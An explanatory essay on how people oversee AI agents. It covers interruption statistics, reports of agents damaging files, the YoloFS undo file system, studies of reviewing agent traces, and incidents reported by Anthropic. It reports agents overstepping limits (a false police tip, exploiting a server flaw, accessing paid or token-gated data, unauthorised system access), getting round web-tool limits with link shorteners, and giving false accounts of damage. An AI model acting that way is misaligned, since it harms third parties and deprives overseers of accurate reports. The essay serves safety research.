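The figures could also mean that many people stop checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even they leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those turns contained something they should have stopped.

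In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Preventing damage isn't among the common reasons listed, but some corrections may have prevented it, so the reasons don't show how often interrupting does.

A shift from manual to automatic sessions could explain the whole rise only if people behaved very differently in the two. If the automatic share rose from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in manual ones for the average to rise from 5% to 9%. Something else probably changed as well. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review. Office workers might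 therefore not show the same pattern.

Some users may be directing their attention better while others are disengaging, and the same person may do either on different days. Planting harmful actions in automatic sessions and measuring how long users took to stop them would help distinguish the two, but the study didn't do this.

A user's chance to interrupt also depends on how long a turn lasts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to stay and watch. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 540 actions in 45 minutes, and a user who returns at the end can review those actions but is too late to interrupt them.

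### Files that agents damaged

Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by business customers and other developers. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions a day would need advance approval for fewer than two, and people could review the rest later.

Irreversible harm is much more common in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, the harm was unrecoverable in 40% of cases, with users losing everything affected in 23% and part of it in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

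The two figures are compatible because one is a share of all actions and the other is a share of reported damage, and people are more likely to report damage they can't repair. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on circumstances that the tool call doesn't show. For example, a command that overwrites a file looks the same whether or not there is a copy to restore it from.

Users seem to have had less trouble noticing the damage. Where the reports recorded it, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. But people can't report damage they haven't noticed, so these figures are surely too favourable. The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved silent theft of passwords or keys. Users could not rely on the agents to alert them. In 68% of cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong,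 and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

In 105 of the 290 reports, user review was part of the problem because people had switched off approval, the prompts told them too little, or both. Where the location was known, 42% of the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, into system files, personal files or secrets. Version control, which stores earlier states of a project, can't undo all of this harm because it doesn't cover files elsewhere on the computer or files the user has told it to ignore. Its history is also usually kept in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

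### A file system that waits for the user

The researchers therefore built YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It works in three stages:

1. The agent runs its commands on what looks like the ordinary file system. When a command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
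3. At the end, the user sees the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Holding back an agent's changes doesn't protect the secrets it reads, because a read can't be undone. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command opens a sensitive location, such as her home folder. Her answer can become a rule for any later command that tries to open that location.

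To test whether agents could catch their own mistakes, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. A code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten of the 11 and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it saw the list of changed files and undid the damage in eight of the tasks.

In the remaining three, the agent saw the changes and thought they were normal. One deployment script copied the project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held these changes back, so the user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether a user would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot than they would be among hundreds of edited files.

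The researchers also gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. A program played the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" whenever it could.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
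| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interactions, almost entirely by removing prompts inside the project folder, where interactions fell from 0.8 per task to none. Interactions for files outside the project fell only from 1.1 to 0.9 per task. Codex needed as few interactions as Claude Code with YoloFS because its sandbox lets it write freely within the project.

The count doesn't include the final review before the user commits. If an employee who used to answer 200 prompts a day at 16.3 seconds each now reviews 20 finished tasks, she saves time only if each review takes less than about 2 minutes 43 seconds. She may still review better, because she sees what happened to her files instead of predicting it from a command. YoloFS can't hold back an email, a payment or a change to a database on another machine, so those need their own delay or a check beforehand.

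### Reading an agent's record afterwards

Undo doesn't help a reviewer who believes that nothing went wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find mistakes in a trace, the record of what an agent did and why. They ran three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user.

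In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. The full trace was available, but participants found it long and repetitive.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to that process, which can look sensible even when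 it includes a made-up price.

The specification was also the slowest to use. People spent about nine minutes on average on each wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the citations, though these times include thinking aloud. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. The researchers also wrote the summaries by hand, and software writing them might miss the assumption that mattered.

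For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed, with a difference of 0.18. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. All of these estimates are rough because the study had only 12 people, but the combination is worrying for anyone who relies on undo, because a reviewer who has missed an error and trusts the result has less reason to look again while she can still reverse the damage.

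### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. In an automated test at Anthropic, the agent had to make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying anything, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

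The police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

So the damage was small, but Anthropic's oversight did little to limit it. If the tip had reached a detective, she could have spent weeks on it before anyone at the company knew there was a tip to retract. A later apology would not have returned her time or undone the distress of a grieving family. Late detection can also harm people who never agreed to use the agent, and an employer who counts only its own losses will underestimate L, the severity of a harmful action. Blocking form submissions beforehand would have taken much less effort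 than finding this one afterwards.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that a website offered only to people who had a token or paid a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

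Searching for such incidents afterwards can be an enormous job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, from January, came to light only in August because the scan had missed a set of transcripts. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no further cases as severe. A person spending 16.3 seconds on each flagged transcript would have needed about 41,700 hours, or more than 20 working years.

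Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations before it published the October report. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut-off will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's condition for restoring access is confirmation that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Until then, an agent under test can fill in a form on a saved copy of a website without anybody receiving it, but researchers learn less about how it would behave on the live web, where its users will send it.
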